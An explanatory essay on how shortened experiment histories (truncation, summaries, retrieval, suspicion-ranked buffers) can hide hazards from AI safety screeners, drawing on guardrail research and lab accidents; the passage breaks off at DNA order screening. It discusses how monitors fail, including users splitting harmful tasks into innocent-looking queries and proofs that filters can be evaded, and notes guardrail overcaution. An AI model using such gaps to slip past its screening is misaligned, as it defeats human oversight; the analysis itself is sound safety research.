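# How shortened experiment histories hide hazards from AI safety screening

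## What does a harm screener need from an experiment history?

Harm screening means judging, before anyone runs an experiment, how likely it is to cause injury or damage, and holding it back if the risk is too high. Laboratories have mostly left this to supervisors, safety officers and review committees. Some AI researchers now want AI systems to share the work, especially when the experiments come from an AI. The *screener* is the model or system that makes the judgment, and the *proposal* is the experiment awaiting a decision. The *history* is everything the same experimenter, laboratory or AI system has on file up to that point. A *record* is one entry in the history, whether a past experiment, a step, an order or a result.

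An experimental step that looks harmless in its description may be dangerous because of something that happened four hundred records earlier. A screener therefore needs the experiment's history, or at least the relevant parts of it. These histories get long, and software handles long text by truncating, summarizing or searching it. Any of these methods can leave out the record that reveals the danger.

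### A guardrail without a memory

The most developed proposal for an AI screener comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a "Scientist AI", which would explain data and answer questions with probabilities but would have no goals and take no actions. Their main worry is AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own, and one use they see for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail around such agents. The agent puts forward an action. The Scientist AI considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. (A 2024 paper by Bengio, Cohen and others works out a cautious upper bound to use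 in place of the plain estimate.)

Bengio and colleagues sketch a research cycle in which the Scientist AI holds several competing theories, a second model generates experiments likely to tell them apart, and humans carry out or simulate those experiments. A generator that selects experiments only for the information they provide may propose dangerous ones, so they want the guardrail to screen its output. They cover this screening in one sentence, and in that passage they don't discuss what the guardrail should know about earlier experiments.

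LawZero has published more in 2026. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give a non-technical overview that splits the system into an estimator, which only outputs probabilities, and a generator, which comes up with hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to check. The longer document is a formal safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose guarded use is dangerous. It is a theoretical paper, and empirical validation is on its list of future work. It does contain a precise version of the guardrail rule:

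$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, Q(\text{harm} \mid c,\ \text{release}) - \text{logit}\, Q(\text{harm} \mid c,\ \text{withhold})$$

Here Q is the predictor's probability, c is the context that the surrounding software supplies, and the logit of a probability p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds an answer when Δ reaches a chosen threshold α. As written, the rule governs the release of the Scientist AI's own answers. An experiment is an action, so the rule must be extended before a laboratory can use it. According to the paper, someone must also specify a safe fallback for actions.

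Apart from what the predictor learned in training, its only information about a particular case comes from the query, and its information about earlier events comes from c. Bengio and colleagues write that c typically includes the context of the query and, "optionally, a history of past deployment queries". The history has to be supplied in c because the predictor is stateless by definition. It keeps no memory between queries, so its output depends only on the current one. The designers leave out a persistent internal state as a safety measure because, according to the 2025 proposal, that is where an agent would store its goals and its picture of its own situation. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio calls the intended system "memoryless and state-less".

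A screener with no memory can still use an experiment history that is supplied to it. The software that assembles c therefore has to keep the history, and it has to choose what to include because the safety case also limits the length of queries. LawZero clearly means the guardrail to have some history. In LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), senior research director Iulian Serban says the guardrail will analyze the "actions, responses and history of other AI systems". How it will do so is still open. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article from Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

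The safety case comes close to the problem of experiment histories when it acknowledges that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a larger effect over a whole run. Passing the per-query test therefore doesn't establish that the run is safe. The safety case treats the safety of the run as a separate condition that somebody must check or assume, and it leaves open how to divide a total risk budget among individual decisions.

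### Waste bottle W7

An ordinary accident could happen in a laboratory whose history holds 1,000 records. In record 212, someone empties nitric acid residue into waste bottle W7. In record 640, someone replaces W7's vented cap, which lets gas escape, with a sealed one. The proposed next step, number 1,001, is to discard an ethanol rinse into W7.

Nitric acid reacts violently with alcohols such as ethanol. The reaction gives off heat, carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and the gases build up pressure in a sealed bottle. According to the University of Toledo's *Nitric Acid Disposal Alert*, nitric acid waste is the most common cause of waste bottle explosions that the university's safety office has encountered. The office also warns that the reaction may take minutes, hours or days to start, so the person who poured the second liquid may see nothing wrong and leave.

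Texas Tech University's *Improper handling of nitric acid waste damages a cabinet* describes a case where roughly this happened. Graduate students finished a procedure they had used successfully before and put the wastes into bottles under the fume hood. Several hours later, one bottle exploded and threw glass about 35 feet across the empty laboratory. The university thinks nitric acid waste had mixed with waste containing ethanol, and it lists a very tight cap and the lack of a vented one among the contributing factors. Borwankar (2016) describes an even closer match in *Explosion from Inappropriate Disposal of Nital in a Waste Nitric Acid Container*. A PhD candidate poured leftover nital, an etching liquid made of nitric acid and ethanol, into a waste container that already held diluted nitric acid. The container, which had a label giving its contents, then sat sealed in a cabinet overnight.

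Whether the bottle is capped matters too. UCSB's *Nitric Acid Waste Bottle Reaction* describes a student who poured a similar mixture into a nitric acid waste bottle and happened to leave the cap off. Within 30 seconds the bottle was foaming, splashing and giving off brown gas. Nobody was hurt. The amounts differed from case to case, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that an open bottle can let gas from this kind of reaction escape.

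None of the three steps in the W7 example would make a reviewer pause. Waste bottles are meant to hold residues. Changing a cap is routine, and a sealed cap may even look tidier because it keeps fumes in. People rinse glassware with ethanol every day. The two records are 428 entries apart, perhaps in different handwriting, and whoever recorded the new cap had no reason to mention acid.

Records 212 and 640 form a *dangerous combination*, a set of records that, together with the proposal, creates a hazard that no member creates alone. The definition only works for a specified harm. A chemist who saw only record 212 would already refuse to add ethanol, whatever the cap, because of the foaming and the fumes. The harm here is the bottle bursting, which requires the acid, the ethanol and the seal.

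### One proposal, two estimates

A screener that sees only the proposal estimates P(harm | proposal), the probability of harm given that the laboratory runs it. A screener that also sees the history estimates P(harm | proposal, history). Both can be correct, since they answer different questions. The first is an average of the second over all the histories h that the laboratory might have had:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{proposal}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{proposal}) \, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{proposal}, h)$$

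Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one waste bottle in 5,000 is sealed and holds enough nitric acid to react violently. Suppose also that ethanol makes such a bottle burst with probability 0.4, and any other bottle with probability one in a million. Without the history, the harm estimate is 0.0002 × 0.4 plus about 0.000001, or roughly 0.00008, which is one in 12,000. With records 212 and 640, the estimate is 0.4, nearly five thousand times higher. If the threshold is one in a thousand, the screener without the history approves the proposal and the screener with those records rejects it.

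The first screener has made no mistake in chemistry or arithmetic. Over many laboratories and bottles, its estimate would be right on average, and one bottle in 12,000 would burst. Better training on the same question wouldn't help much, because the question leaves out the fact that decides the case. Without the history, the screener could stop this proposal only if its threshold were below one in 12,000, and it would then block every ethanol rinse headed for a bottle whose contents it can't see. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless proposals it wrongly flags, would be close to 100% for this kind of disposal. Almost all of those rinses are harmless, so a laboratory would soon switch the screener off.

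History can also lower the estimate. If someone had emptied and cleaned W7 in record 700, the rinse would be fine, and a screener that had only records 212 and 640 would reject it needlessly. So collecting every alarming entry isn't enough. The screener needs the bottle's current state, and a history is useful to the extent that this state can be worked out from it.

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested guardrails on 24 scenarios for AI agents in which a change in the situation makes a normally safe action harmful. Standard guardrails that look only at the action caught none of the 24. A validator that also considered the state of the situation caught all of them, with no false alarms on correct interventions. The first result is less surprising than it looks, since the action alone doesn't reveal the harm in such scenarios, but it is a small-scale example of the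 W7 problem.

The rest of Choi and Kwon's study indicates that a screener can have the decisive fact in front of it and still fail to act on it. They gave 12 language models safety dilemmas twice, the second time with a short update that changed which option was safe. On average, a model that had first picked the right option kept it after the update in 32.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions with the same design. They also examined 121 written-out failures from 11 of the models. In every failure from ten of those models, the model acknowledged the update but kept the old choice. The percentages don't carry over to laboratory screening, because many of these dilemmas depend on a model's reluctance to do something usually forbidden, whereas W7 calls for reluctance about something usually fine. The update was also a short note at the end of the prompt, where a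 fact is far easier to find than in entry 212 of 1,000.

### Accidents and divided projects

Nobody in the W7 story means any harm. The records are honest, and the person holding the ethanol would welcome a warning. Someone else might deliberately divide a harmful project so that no single proposal reveals it. Both cases require a screener that can combine records. The deliberate case is harder because that person also has a reason to falsify records or keep them out of the history, and no method of storing or searching a history can recover what was never entered. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues exclude both misuse by people and harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Approving proposal 1,001 without its history would be a mistake of the second kind.

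### Where the signal can get lost

The obvious remedy is to put all 1,000 records into c every time, which is only sometimes possible. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. At 300 tokens per record, the W7 history is 300,000 tokens long, which fits in the context windows of some current models but not others. If each record also includes instrument readings, the history may not fit in any of them.

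The simplest way to shorten a history that doesn't fit is to drop the oldest records. A system that keeps only the latest 500 records retains the sealed cap in record 640 but loses the acid in record 212. The remaining records describe a closed bottle and some ethanol, which appear harmless.

Even if everything fits, the model may miss the two entries among the 998 others. They share little besides a bottle number, and the model has to connect them to each other and to the proposal.

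Another common response is to replace the history with a *summary*. AI systems that carry out research already summarize their own logs. The person or AI writing the summary has to decide what was important, usually before the proposal exists. At record 700, a new cap on a waste bottle seems unimportant, and a summary could fairly describe it as "routine waste handling."

The remaining option is to store every record and fetch a few for each new proposal. Search systems often do this with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The software compares the proposal's embedding with each record's and returns the nearest records. For an ethanol rinse, these may well be a dozen earlier ethanol rinses, all of which went fine.

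All of this assumes that the history is accurate. In another accident at Texas Tech University, incompatible wastes, an acid and an organic solvent, built up pressure in a bottle over a weekend, and the bottle failed when a student handled it. The university lists among the causes a written procedure that still included a nitric acid step the laboratory had dropped.

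## When does shortening a history change the harm estimate?

A laboratory could lose most of its records without any of its safety decisions changing. A one-page list of containers, contents and caps would be as useful as the full history for deciding whether to pour the ethanol rinse into bottle W7, and for other questions about pouring things into containers.

A shortened history can give the same harm estimate as the full one, depending on what it keeps. Statisticians have been able to state this condition exactly for about a century.

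### What the short version must preserve

Write h for the full history and T for whatever procedure shortens it, whether by deleting old records, summarizing them or picking out a few. T(h) is the text that reaches the screener. Using T(h) in place of h is safe if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{proposal}, T(h)) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{proposal}, h)$$

for every history the laboratory might have and every proposal that may follow. The left side is the correct harm estimate for someone who has only the short version, and the right side is the correct estimate for someone who has everything.

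Statisticians call a T(h) of this kind a *sufficient statistic*, an idea that goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1920. To estimate a coin's bias from 100 independent tosses, you only need the number of heads, because the order adds no information about the bias. But that number isn't enough to determine how toss 37 came out. Sufficiency depends on the question, so requiring it for "every proposal that may follow" is demanding. The list of containers and caps is enough to answer questions about pouring, but it may not show whether an oven once held something that makes it unsafe to heat paper there.

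People who build AI agents have arrived at nearly the same equation. According to *FOCUS* (2026), an ideal compressed record of an agent's work should predict the agent's future behavior about as well as the full record does. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) note that a full history is sufficient by construction and ask how little can replace it. The strictest of the three tests they compare requires the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as it would with the full history. A looser one requires only the same success rate, and the loosest, which they adopt, requires only that success not drop by much. In two sets of simulated household and science tasks, their short versions cut the agent's input by up to 71% and 57%. The success rate changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to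 +5.3).

That is a good result for an agent doing chores, but the test is too loose for harm screening. In the invented W7 figures, a bottle bursts once in about 12,000 disposals. Losing every record relevant to that hazard would change the average success rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to detect within an interval seven points wide. The strictest of the three tests has the same weakness because it also averages over the histories the agent usually encounters.

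If a screener only approves or rejects, the harm estimates from the full and shortened histories can differ as long as they fall on the same side of the threshold.

### Two histories with the same summary

The equation fails whenever T turns two histories that differ in danger into the same text. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for AI agents whose earlier work a program has condensed. Suppose someone fitted a sealed cap to the acid bottle in history h₁ and a vented cap in h₂, and both summaries read "routine waste handling." Then T(h₁) = T(h₂), so the screener receives the same input and must treat both cases the same way.

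More reasoning from the same summary cannot separate h₁ from h₂, whether it comes from a more capable model, a longer chain of thought or a second model. Separating them requires new information, such as the original records or a look at the bottle.

The converse also holds. The estimate based on a summary is an average over all the histories that would have produced it. If each possible proposal is equally dangerous after any of those histories, the average equals the estimate from the full history. Whether shortening changes the estimate therefore depends only on which histories T lumps together.

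### One missing fact, in numbers

In this example, two facts about a laboratory's past, A and B, are each true with probability 0.05, independently of each other. The proposal causes harm with probability 0.5 if both are true and 0.0001 otherwise. The screener rejects any proposal whose estimated probability of harm is at least 5%.

If the screener knows A but has no information about B, it has to average over the two possibilities:

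$$0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.025$$

| What the screener goes by | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold | 50% | reject |
| A holds, B unknown | 2.5% | approve |
| A holds, B assumed not to hold | 0.01% | approve |
| Nothing about either | 0.13% | approve |

The 2.5% estimate is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 2.5% happen 2.5% of the time. Consider 10,000 proposals made in laboratories where A holds. B also holds for about 500 of them, and these lead to 250 harms. The other 9,500 lead to about one, so the total is 251 harms, or about 2.5%. Checking only calibration would therefore not reveal a problem, yet the screener approves all 10,000 proposals, including the 500 dangerous ones. If the history had shown whether B held, the screener would have rejected those 500 and approved the rest, resulting in about one harm.

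Approving everything is reasonable given what the screener knows. A 5% threshold means that one harm cancels the value of 20 experiments, so approving everything yields 10,000 minus 20 × 251, or about 4,980, while rejecting everything yields zero. If the screener knew B, the yield would be about 9,480. Leaving out B therefore loses nearly half the value of the work, and changing the threshold can't recover it. At 2%, the screener would stop all 500 dangerous proposals, but also the 9,500 others.

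This would not count as a failure under the Scientist AI's safety case. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what one could reasonably anticipate from the available information, so an honest predictor given A without B should produce a harm estimate of 2.5%.

### "Unknown" and "absent"

In the third row of the table, the screener finds no mention of B and mistakenly concludes that B didn't happen. Its estimate falls to 0.01%, 250 times too low for someone who merely lacks information about B.

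Silence can be evidence, but how much depends on the habits of whoever wrote the summary. Suppose the summarizer mentions B with probability r when B holds, and never invents it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B holds even though the summary doesn't mention it is

$$P(B \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.05\,(1-r)}{0.05\,(1-r) + 0.95}$$

If a summarizer never mentions facts like B (r = 0), the harm estimate stays at 2.5%. If it mentions half of them, the estimate is 1.3%, and if it mentions nine in ten, 0.27%. The estimate should be 0.01% only if the summarizer always mentions them. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the screener's decision would depend on r. The screener can't determine r from the summary, and r is probably lowest for facts that looked routine at the time, like a new cap.

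The difference also matters in practice, because a screener has a reason to ask somebody about B if it treats B as unknown, but not if it treats B as absent.

### When each fact alone means nothing

In the example so far, A by itself raises the estimate from 0.13% to 2.5%, so a careful summarizer might notice that A matters and keep it. In some combinations, no single item raises the estimate by itself.

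Suppose a heater is initially off and has two wall switches, either of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Let A mean that someone has flipped the first switch and B that someone has flipped the second, each with probability 0.5. The heater is on if exactly one of A and B is true, a condition called *exclusive or* (also known as *parity*). The proposal causes harm with probability 0.08 if the heater is on and 0.0001 if it is off.

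With no information, the harm estimate is 4%. If the screener learns that A holds, the heater is on only if B doesn't hold. That has probability 0.5, so the estimate is still 4%. It is also 4% if A doesn't hold, and the same goes for B. Neither fact alone gives any information about the danger, but together they determine it. A summarizer that rates records one at a time, by how much each changes the harm estimate, would rate both at zero and drop both. With 20 such switches, knowing 19 of the 20 facts would still leave the estimate at 4%.

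Exact parity is rare in a laboratory, though swapped labels, reversed connections and toggled valves come close. The problem is also easy to avoid, because a single sentence, "the heater is on," can replace any number of switch records. A summarizer that works out the current state can thus do far better than one that only selects records to keep. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove a general gap of this kind in *Context Compaction Theory*. In one of their examples, a method that can only keep or drop whole items needs log₂ n times as much space as one that can rewrite them, where n is the number of possible items. For 1,024 possible items, it needs ten times as much.

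### How long must a safe summary be?

Working out the current state requires knowing which of its features will matter. If any of them might, there is a lower limit on the length of a summary. The limit comes from a puzzle called INDEX, which Roughgarden (2015) describes in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*. Alice holds a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. Bob holds a number i between 1 and n and wants to know the i-th bit. Alice may send Bob one message, but she has to write it without knowing i.

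Here Alice is the summarizer, her bits are n yes/no facts about the laboratory, and Bob is the screener, who judges a proposal whose harm depends on one of those facts. Suppose Alice always sends n − 1 bits. There are 2ⁿ possible histories and only half as many possible messages, so at least two histories that differ in some fact must produce the same message. If the harm of the next proposal depends on that fact, Bob will be wrong about one of the two histories. A summary that never leads Bob to err therefore needs n bits.

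Even if some errors are tolerated, the message must keep a large share of the bits. In *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove that if Bob must recover any bit he chooses with probability at least p, the message needs at least (1 − H(p))n bits. The entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a yes/no event of probability p is. The message therefore needs at least 53% of the bits at an error rate of 10%, and at least 92% at an error rate of 1%.

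For a thousand facts, this shouldn't worry anyone who runs a laboratory much, because a thousand bits is only 125 bytes, the size of a short text message. Written out in words at ten tokens each, the thousand answers would take 10,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for the full W7 history. The thousand-bit figure assumes that each fact is as likely to be true as false. If each one holds with probability 0.05, like A and B, a good code needs only about 290 bits on average.

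Tirmazi and colleagues work through a case that resembles hazard screening. A coding agent has recorded which external packages a project uses, and later someone asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with security flaws. Because the list could name any package, a summary of the record must identify the project's packages exactly, which takes about as much space as storing them outright. The chemical equivalent would be a stockroom inventory checked against a later warning about certain substances. By the same formula, an inventory of 200 chemicals out of 100,000 possible ones needs at least about 1,800 bits, so it can't be shortened much, but it is already small.

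The bound doesn't explain the loss of W7's sealed cap, since one bit would have preserved that fact. The bound matters when there are very many relevant facts, or when nobody can list them in advance. The second problem seems more serious for research, because a checklist preserves only the facts that whoever wrote it foresaw, and experiments are partly a way of finding out what nobody foresaw. For example, a solvent's lot number doesn't matter until the supplier recalls the lot, and the grease on a glass joint doesn't matter until someone proposes to run pure oxygen through the joint.

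The limit is also only a lower bound, and an actual summarizer may do much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues told Anthropic's summarizing service, running Claude Opus 4.8, that it would have to say which web addresses had been on a list of 15,000. Its summaries produced error rates of 50% to 56%, no better than guessing. A standard data structure of the same size would have given wrong answers to about a third of the questions.

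The neatest solution is for the screener to keep the original histories and shorten them only after the proposal arrives. This is like letting Bob speak first. He sends i, which takes about ten bits for a thousand facts, and Alice answers with one bit. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, which picks blocks from an agent's stored history after a new request arrives.

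Most coding agents don't reread the full history, because that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarize an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens costs about $13 and takes at least 26 minutes. That is impractical for an agent that needs an answer every few seconds, but it might be acceptable for an experiment that will occupy a laboratory for a day. A screener that only has to estimate harm could also skip most of the writing, which accounts for $5 of the cost and nearly all of the 26 minutes.

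A shortened history is less reliable when someone deliberately divides a harmful project. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that summaries are equivalent to one-way messages, but their proof doesn't cover an opponent who reads the summary before choosing the question. A summary that is wrong about only 10% of facts offers little protection if that opponent can see which facts are wrong.

### Assuming the worst

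If the screener can't know what a summary left out, it could assume the worst. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a similar rule for a guardrail that has to estimate harm when the true theory of the world is unknown. They compare the guardrail to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows who. Taking the committee's highest harm estimate is safe because the right member's estimate can't be higher, whereas an average may be lower than the right member's estimate.

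Some theories are too far-fetched to deserve a seat, so the bound covers only plausible ones:

$$\max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{data}, \tau_i, x)$$

Here x is the proposed action in its context, each τᵢ is a theory, and I^α is the set of plausible theories. Theories are ranked by their probability given the data, and a theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α admits more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm.

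The same idea applies to lost records, with histories in place of theories. The screener considers every plausible history that would have produced the summary and uses the one in which the proposal is most dangerous. When the screener knows A but not B, the histories fall into two groups, one without B (95%) and one with it (5%). With α = 0.04, both groups count as plausible, the harm estimate is 50%, and the screener rejects the proposal. With α = 0.06, the group with B no longer counts as plausible and the estimate falls to 0.01%, which repeats the mistake of treating "unknown" as "absent". The theorem doesn't justify this lower estimate, because it requires α to be smaller than the probability of the history that actually happened, and that history may include B.

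Only a small α is safe, then, but it blocks too many proposals. A proposal passes only if the summary rules out every dangerous combination that the proposal could complete, and summaries seldom record what didn't happen. For nearly any waste bottle, "routine waste handling" is consistent with a history in which the bottle contains acid and has a sealed cap, so the cautious screener would stop nearly every ethanol rinse.

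Bengio and colleagues saw the same thing in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a set level counted as an explosion and ended the game. They ran 10,000 games per setting. With α near zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α near one, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. They list overcaution first among their open problems.

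Lost records are worse than uncertain theories in one way. As data come in, mistaken theories usually lose credibility, so the cautious bound can relax. But the contents of a deleted record stay unknown unless a later record happens to mention the same bottle or someone checks the bottle.

*SAGE* (2026), a guardrail design for generative AI, uses a milder rule, which takes the highest expected loss over all the beliefs that the evidence allows. If the screener is sure only that B's probability lies between 2% and 8%, the worst-case harm estimate is 4%, and the proposal passes. If the range extends to 15%, the estimate rises to 7.5%, and the proposal fails. The result therefore depends on who sets the range and on what grounds.

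The cautious estimate may be more useful for flagging a case for review than for deciding it. When the average is 2.5% but the worst case is 50%, a missing fact could change the decision, so someone should check the original records before the screener approves or rejects anything.

### Limits that more records would not remove

All of these are limits of memory, so keeping the right record helps where adding computation doesn't. Other research finds limits of computation, where a filter has the whole text but can't determine in time whether it is harmful.

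Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove two limits on filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there can be language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model reliably separates harmful prompts from innocent ones. The second, stronger result is that in some settings no efficient filter can pick out harmful outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model did. They apply this to the plan to have one Scientist AI generate experiments and a more powerful one check them, and conclude that the checker may fail to detect all the dangerous experiments. They also argue that if a guardrail has to be as capable as the system it guards, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all.

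These proofs show that bad cases exist, not what share of real experiments would be hard to judge. Ball and colleagues grant that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning about an AI system that deliberately hides something, but it has little to do with W7, where any chemist who saw both records would recognize the danger at once.

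Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, add a limit that more computing time cannot remove. Some rules are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a text breaks them. If a model can produce any text, a guard that blocks everything such a rule forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts. This result also has limited practical force, because it sets no minimum for the average error rate, and a guard can still enforce such a rule exactly when outputs have a maximum length, as experiment proposals normally do.

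Amer and colleagues also prove a positive result that fits experiment histories well. It concerns a monitor that watches actions as they happen and can stop each one before it takes effect. The monitor's rule may forbid whole sequences of actions, such as adding acid to a bottle, then sealing the cap, then adding ethanol. An exact monitor exists whenever an algorithm can decide which sequences the rule forbids, which is easy in this example. But the theorem assumes that the monitor receives every action since the beginning, so the guarantee no longer applies if it receives only the latest 500.

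## What is missed when old or outside records are cut off?

The crudest way to shorten a history is *truncation*, in which a fixed rule discards records, usually the oldest first, regardless of their content. It takes almost no work, and the screener gets the remaining records in their original wording. But a record's age and where someone filed it are poor guides to whether it matters for the next experiment.

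A *rolling window* truncates a history to its latest k records. With k = 100, the screener judging the ethanol rinse gets only records 901 to 1,000, which leaves out the acid in record 212 and the sealed cap in record 640. The window would need at least 361 records to include the cap and at least 789 to include both.

A history between those two lengths helps very little. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fifth of all waste bottles are sealed. A screener whose history includes W7's cap but not its contents would then estimate the chance of a burst at about one in 2,500. That is five times the estimate without any history, but still well under the threshold of one in a thousand.

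Keeping only a window of recent records loses combinations of records faster than it loses single records. If the two records of a dangerous pair could be anywhere among 1,000, a window of the latest 500 contains both only a quarter of the time, and a window of the latest 100 contains both about 1% of the time. If the hazard depends on three earlier records, the 500-record window contains all three an eighth of the time. Real pairs aren't scattered at random, because the steps of one project tend to sit close together, so a window will usually do better than this within a project. It does worse on hazards that span projects, such as when one person fills a bottle and another changes its cap much later.

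### Records, days and tokens

A record drops out of a rolling window when enough newer records follow it, regardless of how much time has passed. A laboratory that writes five records a day fills a 100-record window in 20 working days. An automated laboratory that runs around the clock and writes 500 a day fills it in under five hours, even though the acid is equally dangerous in both. A change in record-keeping can also shorten the period the window covers. If new software logs every liquid transfer separately, where the old software logged one entry per procedure, 100 records may cover a tenth as much work.

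Some systems set the limit in tokens, so long records displace the most entries. At the 300 tokens per record assumed for W7, one 30,000-token instrument printout displaces a hundred ordinary entries.

A time limit, such as the last 90 days, doesn't depend on how busy the laboratory is, but a laboratory that reopens after a longer closure will have an empty history even though its chemicals are still in the cupboards. No single cutoff suits every hazard, because some last much longer than others. A hot plate cools within an hour or so, and after that the record of someone switching it on hardly matters. Nitric acid in a closed bottle is still there a year later. Diethyl ether, a common solvent, slowly forms explosive peroxides in storage, so the record of when someone opened the can becomes more important over time.

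Truncation has an advantage over summarizing because the screener can know exactly where the cut is. A line such as "records 1 to 900 not shown" should be enough for a sensible screener to treat W7's contents as unknown rather than harmless. But most proposals involve some bottle, instrument or sample older than the window, so a screener that stopped to ask every time would hold up most proposals.

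A screener also lacks the records that other organizations hold. Laboratories buy used equipment, work on samples that a contractor prepared, and share waste rooms with the group next door. If W7 had been next door when the acid was added, record 212 would be in the neighbors' notebook, and a screener would miss it even with the laboratory's full history. This kind of omission is harder to allow for because the laboratory's own records still run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap and look complete.

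### Keeping the most suspicious records

If a screening system has room for only a few records, it could keep the most worrying ones instead of the latest. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the related problem of recognizing chatbot users who spread a harmful task over many questions that each look innocent. They assume the company running the chatbot can trace all of a user's questions to one account. A second model, the classifier, then decides from those questions whether the user is harmful.

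The first method considered was a rolling window, in which the classifier reads the user's latest k questions, with k below 100 because the classifier can't take in more. This worked well when about half of a harmful user's questions were harmful. It failed when many harmless questions came between the harmful ones, because they pushed the earlier harmful questions out of the window, much as 360 routine entries push out W7's cap.

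Their replacement is a buffer ranked by suspicion. A version of Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, scores the harmfulness of each question separately. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring questions, or all of them if the user has asked fewer than 30. It passes these, most suspicious first, to a classifier that labels the user as harmful or benign. A high-scoring question therefore stays in the buffer however many harmless ones follow it. The simulated users had between 10 and 400 past questions, so the buffer held 7.5% of the longest histories.

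Brown and colleagues report the results as *AUC* (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of harmful cases that a detector catches against the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful user a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector yields 1.

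With the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 when a Llama Guard model trained for the task made the final judgment, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, made it. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model being better at learning from the information in its input. Because the starting figures come from judging questions one at a time, with no memory, the gains don't show how much better a ranked buffer is than a rolling window of the same size.

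Even a detector with an AUC of 0.86 can raise many false alarms. If we assume, for illustration, that the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of harmful users flags about 69% of harmless ones at an AUC of 0.71 and about 40% at 0.86. If one user in a thousand is harmful, 40% still means about 450 false alarms for each harmful user caught. The smaller gain, from 0.76 to 0.79, only lowers the share of harmless users flagged from about 61% to 56%. The buffer also didn't fully solve the rolling window's problem. When harmful users asked a larger proportion of harmless questions, the false-positive rate still rose significantly for every classifier in the study.

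For experiment histories, the more serious weakness is in the ranking. A record enters the buffer only if it looks suspicious by itself, but records that are dangerous in combination may not look suspicious individually. A better classifier at the second stage can't recover records that the ranking left out.

In the chatbot test, ranking worked as well as it did because the questions that made up a harmful task differed slightly from harmless ones. The standard Llama Guard could barely tell them apart, with an AUC of 0.60, but training on a fifth of the data raised this to 0.76. A record of a new cap on a waste bottle has no such hint of harm. In a chemistry laboratory, the 30 highest scores would probably go to work with toxic gases, open flames and high pressures. The nitric acid residue might rank somewhere in the middle, and the cap near the bottom. Even if these two records had the same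 chance as any others of ranking in the top 30, both would do so in only about one in 1,150 histories of 1,000 records.

The two tasks also differ in how much evidence they need. A user who has asked forty harmful questions is still recognizable from ten of them. The W7 screener needs two particular records, and having only one is nearly as bad as having none. Those records matter because the next proposal involves ethanol, but the ranking gives each record the same score whatever is proposed next. Searching for records that resemble the proposal would account for the ethanol, but it can miss half of a hazard for a different reason.

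### DNA orders over time

The sale of synthetic DNA is one field where government policy includes screening over time. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders first check each one for a *sequence of concern*, a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The order corresponds to the proposal being screened, and the customer's past orders to the history.

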